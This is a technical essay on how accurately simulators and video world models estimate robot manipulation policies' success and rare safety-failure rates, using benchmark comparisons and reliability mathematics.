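The best policy fails in 15% of LIBERO rollouts and 33.3% of rollouts in the comparison model, where it drops from first to last among these three. A video model that spoils a fixed share of successful attempts will lower the measured success rate by more percentage points for a policy that succeeds more often. That explains the similar errors in the first two rows, where the model lost about 15% of the successes. For the best policy, it lost 22%. Davies and colleagues point out that a simulator that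 underrates good policies is of little use for choosing between checkpoints.

A policy trained inside PrimeSim could learn to exploit errors in the video, as some navigation policies did in Habitat. After 200 training steps, one such policy had a success rate of 71.9% in PrimeSim and 73.2% in LIBERO, so there was no sign of this in a short run.

*BWM* (2026) also checks its policy rankings against a physics simulator. In its test on real hardware, simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.908, but that test used a single policy across several tasks. It shows that the video simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but doesn't show whether it can rank policies.

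### How an imperfect judge changes the rate

Even if every generated video were correct, someone or something would still have to decide which ones show a failure. Let $f$ be the true failure rate, $m$ the share of failures that the judge misses, and $a$ the share of successes that the judge wrongly calls failures. Then

$$\text{reported failure rate} = (1-m)f + a(1-f)$$

The first term is the failures the judge catches, and the second is the false alarms. For example, a judge might miss 30% of failures ($m=0.30$) and give a false alarm on 2% of successes ($a=0.02$).

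| True failure rate | Reported failure rate | Reported rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 8.8% | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 |

The reported rate rises with the true rate whenever $m+a$ is less than 1, so a developer could use this judge to rank policies correctly. But when the true rate is above $a/(a+m)$, which is 6.25% here, missed failures outnumber false alarms and the policy looks safer than it is. Below that rate, it looks more dangerous than it is.

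A true failure rate of 0.1% means 10 failures in 10,000 rollouts. The judge catches 7 of them and also flags about 200 successes. A person could watch the flagged videos in a day or so and throw out the false alarms, which would bring the estimate down to 0.07%. The other 3 failures would still be among the nearly 9,800 videos nobody checked.

In principle, a user who knows $m$ and $a$ can reverse the formula:

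$$f=\frac{\text{reported rate}-a}{1-m-a}$$

This correction works well for common failures, but rare ones require a very precise estimate of $a$. If the true $a$ is 0.020 and the user's estimate is 0.021, the corrected failure rate in the last row of the table becomes negative. Measuring $a$ to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence would take about 75,000 rollouts known to be successful.

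The ranking can also be wrong if the judge is better at spotting one policy's failures than another's. Suppose policy A fails in 20% of rollouts, usually by leaving the cup just outside the box, and the judge misses half of these failures. Policy B fails in 15%, usually by dropping the cup on the floor, and the judge misses only 10% of these. If the judge also marks 2% of each policy's successes as failures, it reports failure rates of 11.6% for A and 15.2% for B, which ranks A above B even though A fails more often.

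When policies rarely fail, a small difference in the judge's false alarm rates can reverse their ranking. Suppose policy C fails in 0.1% of rollouts and policy D in 1%, and the judge misses 30% of failures for both. C's unusual movements lead the judge to flag 3% of its successes as failures, compared with 1% of D's. The measured failure rates are then 3.1% for C and 1.7% for D, although C fails a tenth as often as D.

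The rule for combining verdicts also affects $m$. Davies and colleagues run a classifier on every image and count the rollout as a success if the classifier labels any image a success. If such a classifier wrongly labelled one image in 1,000 a success, and its errors were independent, a failed rollout of 300 images would be counted as a success 26% of the time. Neighbouring images look alike, so the errors would cluster and the real figure would be lower, but longer videos would still make this mistake more likely.

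Zbinden and colleagues' classifier instead checks for both task completion and physical impossibilities, such as a gripper passing through an object. It counts a rollout as a success only if the task is completed before anything impossible happens. This stops an impossible grasp from counting as a success, but it also means that a flaw in the video counts against the policy, so a real success can become a simulated failure.

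The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.836 between the classifier and human raters and 0.811 between the two raters. By this measure, the classifier agrees with the raters about as well as the two raters agree with each other, which is a good result for automated ranking. But the correlation doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms, so it can't be used to find $m$ and $a$.

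Agreement between judges cannot reveal an error in the video. If the needle snaps into a misaligned gripper in the video, the classifier and both raters will correctly label it a successful grasp. Simulated success rates were 14 points too high with human raters and 15.3 points too high with the classifier, so replacing the raters with the classifier made little difference to the bias.

The same formula can describe the video model's errors, with $m$ as the share of real failures that become successes in the video and $a$ as the share of real successes that become failures. If the video shows 20% of real failures as successes and the judge misses 30% of the rest, the judge catches only 56% of real failures. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel, as when the judge's false alarms offset failures missing from the video. A small error in the final rate, such as HF-WM's 2.41 points, therefore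 doesn't show that both the video model and the judge are accurate.

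## Why matching averages does not mean matching failures

Errors can also cancel across rollouts. Suppose a policy puts jars on a shelf, and a tester runs 100 paired rollouts, each with a simulated and a real attempt from the same starting position. The invented results below show how many pairs had each combination of outcomes.

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 60 | 20 | 80 |
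| Simulated failure | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The success rate is 80% in both simulation and reality, so the mean absolute error is zero. Yet the simulated and real robots never fail on the same jar.

The table contains two kinds of disagreement. A simulation-only success is a pair in which the policy succeeds in simulation and fails on the robot, and a real-only success is the reverse. If $n$ pairs include $b$ simulation-only successes and $c$ real-only ones, then

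$$S-R=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{share of pairs that disagree}=\frac{b+c}{n}$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are both 20, so the difference between the success rates is zero but 40% of the pairs disagree.

A real robot and its simulation can have the same failure rate but fail for different reasons. Suppose each handles 100 jars and drops 20, but the real robot drops the 20 wet jars while the simulated robot drops the 20 tall ones. A developer who studies the simulated failures will improve the grip on tall jars, which won't prevent any of the real failures. If the policy moves to a warehouse where half the jars are wet, its real failure rate will rise to 50%, while the simulated rate will stay at 20% as long as the share of tall jars stays the same.

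Simulated and real rollouts will sometimes disagree even if the simulator is perfect, because a policy can succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting position. If a policy has an 80% chance of success from every position, two real rollouts from the same position will agree only 68% of the time (64% both succeed and 4% both fail). To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator, a tester would have to repeat the real rollouts and see how often they agree.

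### Paired rollouts in SO-101 Bench

The SO-101 is a 3D-printed robot arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. *SO-101 Bench* compares a real arm with a simulated copy on tasks such as putting objects in a bin or placing one object between two others. It tests five policies that were not trained on any real data from this set-up. Four are generalist policies. The fifth combines one of them, Galaxea 0.5, with OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to move the arm, and Galaxea 0.5 does the grasping.

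Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts once in simulation and once on the real robot. Experimenters overlaid the outlines of the simulated objects on the real camera's view of the table to match the starting positions. The counts below follow from the published success and agreement rates.

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Both succeed | Simulation only | Real only | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
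| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 28 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 19 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 8 | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 7 | 15 | 1 | 22 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 7 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| All five | 56% | 35% | 69 | 57 | 10 | 89 |

The simulator ranks all five policies correctly, with a Spearman correlation of 1 and an MMRV of zero, but it overestimates their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the policy. Paired simulated and real outcomes agree in 56% to 91% of layouts. In 57 of the disagreements, the policy succeeds only in simulation, and in the other 10 it succeeds only on the real robot.

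Failure in simulation was a useful warning of failure on the real robot. When a policy failed in simulation, it also failed on the real robot in 89 of 99 cases (90%), compared with a failure rate of 65% across all real rollouts. Success in simulation was much less informative, since policies still failed on the real robot in 57 of the 126 cases where they succeeded in simulation.

The simulator also misses a larger share of the best policy's failures. That policy, GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5, failed on 16 real layouts but succeeded on 10 of them in simulation. MolmoAct2 failed on 38 real layouts and succeeded on only 4 of them in simulation. Someone using the simulator to decide whether to deploy the best policy would therefore see fewer than half of the layouts on which it fails in the real world.

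MolmoAct2 has the highest agreement, at 91%, partly because it nearly always fails in both settings. If its simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, they would still agree about 68% of the time. GR00T N1.7's outcomes agree 56% of the time, compared with 47% if they were unrelated. Raw agreement rates can therefore be misleading when policies have very different success rates.

The simulation is optimistic partly because its bin is much heavier than the real plastic one. The arm can easily knock the real bin out of place, and a rollout counts as a failure if the bin moves more than half an inch. *SO-101 Bench* attributes much of the low real-world success on the bin tasks to this difference in mass. Of the best policy's 16 real-world failures, 5 involved knocking the bin.

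The same wrong mass affected the policies very differently. With a single object to put in the bin, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in all nine simulated rollouts but only three of the nine real ones, while MolmoAct2 succeeded in five of each. A heavy bin helps only the policies that touch it. Nine layouts are too few to measure the effect for each policy, but a single correction for all five policies would probably fit some of them badly.

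The bin can't explain all of the extra successes in simulation. Of the 47 across the five policies, 24 come from the two bin tasks and 23 from tasks with no bin. Many of the larger objects were also 10% to 30% smaller in simulation than in reality, which may have made them easier to grasp or to fit between neighbouring objects.

### When both rollouts fail

If the simulated and real rollouts in a pair both fail, they count as agreeing, even if the robot grasped the wrong object in simulation and dropped the right one in reality.

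*SO-101 Bench* examines this in a separate experiment with two versions of GR00T N1.6. One learned from real demonstrations and ran on the real arm, and the other learned from simulated demonstrations and ran in the simulator. The experiment used 906 pairs of rollouts, matched by instruction and objects. For three of the tasks, people then sorted the failures by whether the robot chose the wrong object, failed to grasp or release an object, or put it in the wrong place.

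| Kind of failure | Share of real failures | Share of simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 21% | 24% |
| Grasping | 24% | 35% |
| Placement | 55% | 41% |

The two settings have fairly similar mixes of failure categories. About 13% of the failures in one setting would have to change category to make the mixes equal. But in the 144 pairs where both rollouts failed, the two failures were in the same category only 47% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

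This is weak evidence against the simulator, because the two policies had different training data and the objects' exact positions didn't match. The experiment does show that a similar mix of failures can hide large differences between individual rollouts. A developer who only wants to know whether grasping or placement needs more work could still use the simulated mix of failures.

SIMPLER's drawer-opening results include a more serious failure that the score doesn't record. The start-of-training checkpoint has a success rate of 0% both in simulation and on the real robot, so the two scores match exactly. But Li and colleagues explain in a footnote that they stopped its real trials after two attempts because the policy might have damaged the robot. A policy that never moved the arm would also have scored zero, so the success rate, though correct, doesn't distinguish a harmless policy from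 one that might damage the robot.

### Failures under different kinds of change

Averages can also match because errors cancel between conditions. Suppose a policy on a real robot succeeds 50% of the time when objects move to new positions and 30% of the time with unfamiliar objects. If a simulator swaps those two rates and gets everything else right, the average success rate will be correct, but a developer will work on new positions even though the policy fails more often with unfamiliar objects.

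*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* looks for errors of this kind. It tests five generalist policies on up to nine tabletop tasks in SIMPLER and two other physics simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The tests cover four kinds of change:

- vision, such as blur or different lighting
- layout, meaning new object positions
- language, meaning a reworded instruction
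- behaviour, meaning unfamiliar objects to handle

For each policy, the paper scores sensitivity from 0 for the least damaging change to 1 for the most damaging. The table shows the averages over the five policies.

| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Language | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
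| Behaviour | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | not tested |

On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced every policy's performance the most, and changes in appearance reduced it almost the least. REALM reproduces this pattern well. In VLA-Arena, new positions reduced every policy's performance the most and unfamiliar objects reduced it fairly little, so a developer using it would probably spend too much time on handling new positions.

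VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when only the instruction changed, with a Spearman correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, but its Spearman correlation was 0 when the scene's appearance changed. Good ranking agreement under one kind of change therefore doesn't guarantee agreement under another, and neither Spearman correlation nor MMRV shows which change is the most harmful.

The paper reports that simulators that rank policies better also reproduce the pattern of sensitivity better. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three simulators. The real sensitivities are also noisy, because each policy had just five real rollouts for each task and kind of change. Because the scale is relative, a matching pattern is weak evidence of how often the policy fails.

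Tests with the same label can also differ, so a failure rate for "layout changes" means little without details of what moved and how far. REALM's original layout test moved or changed only the objects around the target, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement. For this study, the researchers moved the target as well.

REALM includes another case where success rates changed but the order of the policies did not. In a task where the robot had to put a banana in a box, the researchers replaced the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, with a little extra training for each. The paper presents the stable order as evidence that small mismatches between objects don't spoil a ranking. Someone estimating how often the robot fails would still have to use the right object, because the success rates changed with the object.

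Extra training on a few simulated demonstrations can improve both the ranking of policies and the pattern of failures, but only up to a point. In REALM, it raised the average Spearman correlation for policy rankings from 0.700 to 0.875 and reduced the average error in sensitivity from 0.110 to 0.041. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of sensitivity matched reality less well than it had without any extra training, which a developer who checked only the ranking could easily have missed.

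### ManiGuard's comparison with a real robot

The most direct evidence about safety comes from ManiGuard, a set of simulated household tasks that Peng and colleagues built to check safety rules separately from task success. Before each rollout, the software turns the written rule into a small state machine. It checks the objects' positions and contacts at every step. If an object topples or falls, the state machine moves to a "violated" state and stays there, even if the object later ends up in the right place. Violations that happen before the robot touches anything don't count against the policy.

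Peng and colleagues compared simulation with a real robot using three policies trained on their simulated demonstrations: π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6. In one scene, the robot had to take an object from among closely packed tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the other, it had to open a drawer without knocking over the objects around it. Each policy attempted both scenes in their original form and in a changed form, with the target recoloured in half of the changed rollouts and the objects repositioned in the other half. Each of the twelve combinations of policy, scene and condition had 30 simulated and 30 real rollouts.

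The table gives counts out of 30 rollouts, with the simulated count before the real one. A safe success is a completed task with no violation.

| Scene | Policy | Task success | Safe success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tableware, original | π0.5 | 24 / 26 | 24 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| | π0 | 23 / 20 | 23 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 10 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Tableware, changed | π0.5 | 18 / 27 | 18 / 13 | 0 / 17 |
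| | π0 | 15 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 0 / 20 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, original | π0.5 | 13 / 16 | 12 / 16 | 6 / 4 |
| | π0 | 9 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 4 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, changed | π0.5 | 8 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 4 / 19 |
| | π0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 6 / 14 |
| | GR00T N1.6 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 4 |
| All 360 rollouts | | 131 / 134 | 127 / 102 | 46 / 123 |

Overall, the policies completed the task in 36% of simulated rollouts and 37% of real ones. They broke the safety rule in 13% of simulated rollouts and 34% of real ones. Comparing only average task success would have made this simulator look almost perfect.

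The largest difference is in the tableware scene with changed conditions. The simulation recorded no violations in 90 rollouts, while the real robot had 53. π0.5 completed the task in 18 simulated rollouts and 27 real ones, but it dropped or knocked something over in 14 of those 27. Someone who looked only at task success would have thought the simulation underestimated this policy.

Across the twelve cells, the Pearson correlation between simulation and reality is 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, but only 0.09 for violations. A cell's violation rate in simulation therefore barely predicts its rate in reality.

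Peng and colleagues write that "simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is." The first half is true of safe success. In all four combinations of scene and condition, π0.5 has the most safe successes and GR00T N1.6 the fewest, both in simulation and on the robot. But it isn't true of the violation rate, which is what most people would understand by "safer". Peng and colleagues call the violation rate an exception and report that simulation gives a strict order for six pairs of policies, but only two of those orderings hold on the real robot.

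All six pairs come from the drawer scene, because the policies tie at zero violations in the simulated tableware scenes. In the changed drawer scene, the simulated order is the exact reverse of the real order. GR00T N1.6 has the most violations in simulation (9) and the fewest on the real robot (4), while π0.5 has the fewest in simulation (4) and the most on the real robot (19). For these rollouts, MMRV is 0 when calculated from safe success and 0.44 when calculated from violations.

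Safe success can agree so well because it mostly measures whether the policy can do the task. In simulation, 127 of the 131 completed tasks were safe, so task success and safe success were nearly the same. A harmless failure lowers the score as much as one that breaks a glass. Safe success is still a sensible measure for a developer who wants a capable and careful policy, because a policy that does nothing can't score well on it.

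The simulator also reproduces some dangerous behaviour. GR00T N1.6 sometimes opened the drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and on the real robot. A developer could have discovered this problem in simulation and worked on it without breaking anything, but the simulated rollouts would not have shown how often it happened on the real robot.

### How far to trust the comparison

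Some of the difference in violations may come from scoring, since software checked the simulated rollouts and an operator judged the real ones. If a cup tips and lands against its neighbour, the operator may call that a violation when the software does not. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. There was just one scene for each kind of task, so another arrangement of tableware might have given quite different numbers.

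ManiGuard's larger simulated test makes the zeros in the tableware scene look suspicious. Four policies trained on its demonstrations touched an object in nearly 3,000 rollouts of tableware tasks, and the software recorded no violations. On the real robot, the operator saw 57 violations in 180 rollouts of three of those policies. The simulated tableware may be too hard to knock over, or the check may miss events that a person would count. Peng and colleagues' data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

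A violation rate can also be low because the robot does nothing. It is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{violation})=P(\text{touch})\times P(\text{violation}\mid\text{touch})$$

The overall violation rate is the chance that the robot touches an object used in the task, multiplied by the chance of a violation once it has. Before extra training, π0 touched an object in 56% of ManiGuard's standard simulated rollouts and broke the rule in 30% of those, for an overall violation rate of 17%. After training, it touched an object in 96% of rollouts and broke the rule in 25% of those. Its overall violation rate rose to 24% because it touched objects more often, even though it broke the rule less often when it did.

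A simulator can give the right violation rate for the wrong reason. If a policy touches objects in half of its simulated rollouts and breaks the rule in 40% of those, its violation rate is 20%, the same as that of a real robot that always touches an object and breaks the rule 20% of the time. Better camera images might then lead the simulated policy to touch objects every time. If it still broke the rule in 40% of rollouts with contact, its violation rate would double to 40%. Reporting how often the policy touches an object separately from how often it breaks the rule when it does would expose the error earlier.

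### Why violations depend on small details of contact

Task success usually depends on where the object ends up. A robot can reach a cup along many paths and grip it in several places, and a policy that regularly receives new camera images can correct a small mistake. The policies in ManiGuard receive new images after every eight actions. A safety violation can happen in a fraction of a second, and it still counts even if the policy later corrects the robot's motion.

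Consider a robot reaching for a cup and brushing against a glass. Let $W$ be the weight of the glass, $\mu$ its friction with the table, $b$ half the width of its base and $h$ the height at which the arm pushes it. Under a slow sideways push, the glass starts to slide when the force exceeds $\mu W$. It starts to tip when the force exceeds $Wb/h$. It therefore tips instead of sliding if

$$\mu > \frac{b}{h}$$

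If the glass's base is 6 cm wide and the arm pushes it 10 cm above the table, the glass tips instead of sliding when the friction coefficient exceeds 0.3. If the simulator uses 0.25 but the real value is 0.35, the glass slides safely aside in simulation and tips over in reality. The robot may still go on to pick up the cup in both cases, so task success can be the same.

The height of the push matters just as much. With a friction coefficient of 0.35, the same glass slides if the arm touches it 8 cm above the table and tips if the arm touches it at 9 cm. A one-centimetre error in the arm's path often doesn't spoil a grasp, but here it determines whether there is a violation.

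Weight cancels out of this comparison, but it affects how far an object moves when the arm hits it, as with the bin in *SO-101 Bench*. The bin tasks also show that success depends on contact details when the definition of success includes a rule about them. If that definition had ignored the bin's movement, the bin's wrong mass would probably have affected the success rate much less.

Many violations also happen soon after the first contact, before the policy has made much progress on the task. In ManiGuard's standard simulated drawer tasks, GR00T N1.6 broke the rule in 56 of 105 rollouts. Peng and colleagues found that in half of those 56, the violation came within the first 9% of the time remaining after the robot first touched an object.

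## Why small simulator errors become large errors for rare failures

Shifting a robot arm's path by a centimetre can change whether it knocks over a glass. In most rollouts the arm touches nothing, but it may miss the glass by four centimetres or by four millimetres. We can use those distances to calculate how a small error in the simulator changes the chance of a collision.

A safety margin is a quantity that stays above zero in a safe rollout and falls below zero in a failed one. For a collision, it can be the smallest gap between the arm and the glass, counted as negative if the arm's path runs through the place where the glass stands. The margin varies between rollouts because starting positions, lighting and grips vary. If it follows a normal distribution whose mean lies $b$ standard deviations above zero, then

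$$P(\text{failure})=\Phi(-b)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

Structural engineers use the same calculation, with the strength of a part minus the load on it as the margin. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Reliability* defines the reliability index as $-\Phi^{-1}(P_f)$, where $P_f$ is the failure probability. For a normally distributed margin, this index equals $b$. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) gives the usual target for ordinary structural parts as about 3.5, which corresponds to a yearly failure probability on the order of one in 10,000.

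Course notes from Duke University list the index for a range of failure probabilities. Lowering the failure probability from one in 10 to one in 100 takes an extra 1.05 standard deviations of margin, but lowering it from one in 100,000 to one in a million takes only 0.49. An error of half a standard deviation therefore changes a very small failure probability by about a factor of ten.

### The same error in every margin

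Suppose every policy does half a standard deviation worse in reality than in simulation. If the gap between the arm and the glass has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the simulator's error is 5 mm.

| $b$ in simulation | Simulated failure probability | Real failure probability | Difference (percentage points) | Real divided by simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
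| 3 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.023% | 0.02 | 7.3 |

The simulator ranks the four policies correctly, so the Spearman correlation is 1 and MMRV is 0. The Pearson correlation is 0.997. The mean absolute error is 9.7 percentage points for the two worst policies and only 0.25 percentage points for the two best. A study that tested only the two best could report that small error even though the real robot would fail about five to seven times as often as the simulated one.

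For a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations and a large $b$, the ratio in the last column is approximately

$$\frac{b}{b-\delta}\;e^{\,b\delta-\delta^2/2}$$

The exponent contains the product $b\delta$, so the same error has a larger effect on a safer policy. At $b=5$, the ratio is about 12.

A correction factor measured on common failures is therefore also wrong for rare ones. A tester who found that the worst policy fails 1.9 times as often in reality as in simulation, and applied that factor to the best policy, would predict a failure probability of 0.006%. The real probability is almost four times as high.

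A simulator can also get the average margin right but the spread wrong, for instance by varying friction or sensor noise too little. If the real standard deviation is 25% larger than the simulated one, a policy at $b=1$ fails 1.3 times as often in reality as in simulation, and a policy at $b=4$ fails 22 times as often. When Kadian and colleagues searched for the simulator settings that gave the highest correlation, they ended up with a robot that had no random error in its movements. That may be the best setting for ranking, but it can also remove some of the spread that causes rare failures.

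In practice, simulator error is seldom the same for every policy, as the overweight bin in *SO-101 Bench* showed. Suppose one policy has $b=4$ in simulation and loses a full standard deviation on the real robot, while another has $b=3.8$ and loses only 0.2. Their real values are 3 and 3.6, so the first policy fails more than eight times as often as the second, even though it looked safer in simulation.

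### What the normal curve assumes

The growth of the ratio from 1.9 to 7.3 depends on the shape of the normal distribution, which thins out very quickly far from its mean. A heavier-tailed distribution gives more probability to extreme results. One example has the density

$$f(x)=\frac{2}{\pi\,(1+x^2)^2}$$

which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, like the standard normal. (It is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.) The table compares the two shapes, then moves the heavier-tailed margin half a standard deviation closer to failure.

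| $b$ | Normal margin | Heavier-tailed margin | Heavier-tailed margin after the shift | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% | 22.5% | ×2.5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% | ×2.0 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.69% | 1.14% | ×1.6 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.31% | 0.45% | ×1.5 |

With the heavier tail, the shift matters less as failures become rarer, so the relative effect of a constant error in the margin does not always grow.

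Getting the shape of the distribution wrong is worse. If the simulated margin is normal and the real one has a heavier tail, the two failure probabilities nearly agree at $b=2$, but at $b=4$ the real one is almost 100 times larger. A simulator can thus match the real margin's average and standard deviation, and nearly match the failure rate of a policy that fails 2% of the time, but still be useless for estimating the failure rate of a policy that fails far less often.

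A normal distribution is plausible when many small, independent errors add up, such as slight inaccuracies in each joint of an arm, but less so when a single event, such as a slipping grip, moves the arm or the object a long way at once. JCSS asks structural engineers to calculate failure probabilities with standardised types of distribution. This makes results for different structures comparable, but it doesn't establish which distribution is right for a particular robot.

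### Hazards the simulator leaves out

Some causes of failure don't appear in the simulator at all. Suppose the camera freezes in one of every 1,000 real rollouts and the arm then always hits something, but the simulated camera never freezes. If the simulator is exactly right about everything else and gives a failure probability of $F_{\text{sim}}$, the real one is

$$F_{\text{real}}=0.001+0.999\,F_{\text{sim}}$$

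A policy that fails in 10% of simulated rollouts fails in 10.09% of real ones, a negligible difference, but one that fails in 0.0032% of simulated rollouts fails in 0.103% of real ones, about 33 times as often.

The policy's real failure probability can't fall below 0.1% unless someone fixes the camera or trains the policy to stop when the image freezes. Improving a policy from $b=3$ to $b=4$ cuts its failure probability by a factor of 43 in simulation but only 2.3 on the real robot. The ranking stays correct, and a comparison with 100 real rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no frozen camera.

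A hazard can also be present in the simulator but harmless there. This may have been true of the tableware in ManiGuard, which never toppled in simulation.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three ways of using a simulator to study failures. Falsification looks for any failure, most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable one, and failure probability estimation calculates how likely failure is. Falsification is the least sensitive to the errors described here, because a tester can try to reproduce a simulated failure on the real robot without knowing its probability. Estimation requires correct probabilities. Importance sampling makes rare failures more common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. This saves computing time, but it still estimates the failure probability under the simulator's own distribution,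 so the estimate leaves out failures caused by a frozen camera if the simulator doesn't model one.

### A better average with worse rare failures

Ranking policies by success rate can lead to a bad choice even when the simulator is perfect. Policy A moves quickly along the shortest path and completes 95% of its tasks. Its margin from people's hands has $b=3$. Policy B takes a wider path and completes only 90% because it sometimes runs out of time, but its margin has $b=4$. These are the expected numbers in 100,000 rollouts.

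| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of any kind | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Strikes on a hand | 135 | 3 |

A developer who only wants to get more boxes packed should choose A. Someone who also counts injuries should choose B if they consider a strike more than about 40 times as bad as an ordinary failure, and most people would consider it far worse than that. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* similarly criticizes the standard indices in structural design for treating failure as binary and ignoring its severity.

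Similarly, an arm with a larger average margin can fail more often. An arm that stays 6 cm away from the glass on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, hits it in 0.135% of rollouts, while one that stays 4 cm away on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, hits it in 0.0032%.

### How far apart the two probabilities can be

The margin model requires a guess about the shape of a distribution. A more general limit applies to any policy, simulator and kind of failure. Let $P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{sim}}$ be the distributions of complete rollouts on the robot and in the simulator. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event $A$:

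$$d=\max_A\,\bigl|P_{\text{real}}(A)-P_{\text{sim}}(A)\bigr|$$

An event can be anything that may happen in a rollout, such as the arm touching the glass or the cup reaching the box within ten seconds. Failure is one of these events, so

$$\bigl|F_{\text{real}}-F_{\text{sim}}\bigr|\le d$$

A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means that they have no rollouts in common.

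A simulator with a distance of 0.01 would be extraordinarily good. If a policy fails in 30% of simulated rollouts, it fails in 29% to 31% of real ones, which is precise enough for most users. But if it fails in 0.01% of simulated rollouts, the real failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1.01%, or up to 101 times the simulated rate. It would reach 1.01% if the simulator copied reality exactly, except that in 1% of rollouts the real arm hits the glass and the simulated arm just misses it. Guaranteeing that the real failure rate is at most double a simulated rate of 0.01% would require a distance of at most 0.0001.

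The distance between complete rollouts is close to 1 for any simulator with a camera, because a rendered image almost never matches a photograph pixel for pixel. A more useful distance compares only what determines whether a failure occurs, such as positions and contacts.

The distance $d$ is the largest possible difference between the simulated and real failure probabilities, and the actual difference can be much smaller. For the normal margin with a shift of half a standard deviation, $d$ is 0.197. A policy at $b=0.25$ reaches that maximum, failing in 40% of simulated rollouts and 60% of real ones. At $b=4$ the probabilities differ by only 0.0002, about a thousandth of $d$, but a user who knew only $d$ couldn't rule out a much larger difference.

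### When the ratio has a limit

For rare failures, a limit on the ratio between the two probabilities is more useful than a limit on the difference. This requires comparing individual rollouts. The likelihood ratio $L(\omega)=P_{\text{real}}(\omega)/P_{\text{sim}}(\omega)$ shows how much more likely a particular rollout $\omega$ is in reality than in simulation. If it never exceeds some number $K$, then adding up the probabilities of all the rollouts that end in failure gives

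$$F_{\text{real}}=\sum_{\omega\in\text{fail}}P_{\text{real}}(\omega)\;\le\;K\sum_{\omega\in\text{fail}}P_{\text{sim}}(\omega)=K\,F_{\text{sim}}$$

With $K=3$, a simulated failure probability of 0.01% means the real probability is at most 0.03%. The same factor of three applies when the simulated probability is one in a billion.

The condition is very hard to meet because $K$ has to bound the likelihood ratio for every possible rollout. If a failure that can happen in reality, such as the frozen camera, has zero probability in the simulator, the ratio is infinite and no finite $K$ is large enough.

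For the heavier-tailed margin, a shift of half a standard deviation gives a likelihood ratio that never exceeds 2.7, so the shift can't multiply any failure probability by more than that. For the normal margin, the likelihood ratio grows without limit towards the tail, so no single factor bounds the increase in failure probability for every policy. This is why the ratio between real and simulated failures kept rising with $b$.

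Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive sharper limits that can work even when the likelihood ratio has no maximum. They use an average of the likelihood ratio raised to a power $a>1$, taken over simulated rollouts:

$$F_{\text{real}}\le F_{\text{sim}}^{\,1-1/a}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[L^a]\bigr)^{1/a}$$

The user may choose whichever $a$ gives the lowest limit. For the normal margin at $b=4$, the best $a$ is about 9, which gives a limit of 0.027%, only slightly above the real value of 0.023%.

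So useful limits for rare failures exist. But raising the likelihood ratio to the ninth power makes the average depend mostly on rollouts that almost never occur in simulation, which are the ones a tester knows least about. The calculation is easy in this example because the exact form of the error is known. This kind of limit also becomes infinite if some real rollouts can't occur in the simulator.

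### Errors that add up over a task

Developers usually check a simulator over short periods, for example by comparing the next state it predicts with the state the robot actually reached. Small errors at each step can still make complete rollouts very different from real ones.

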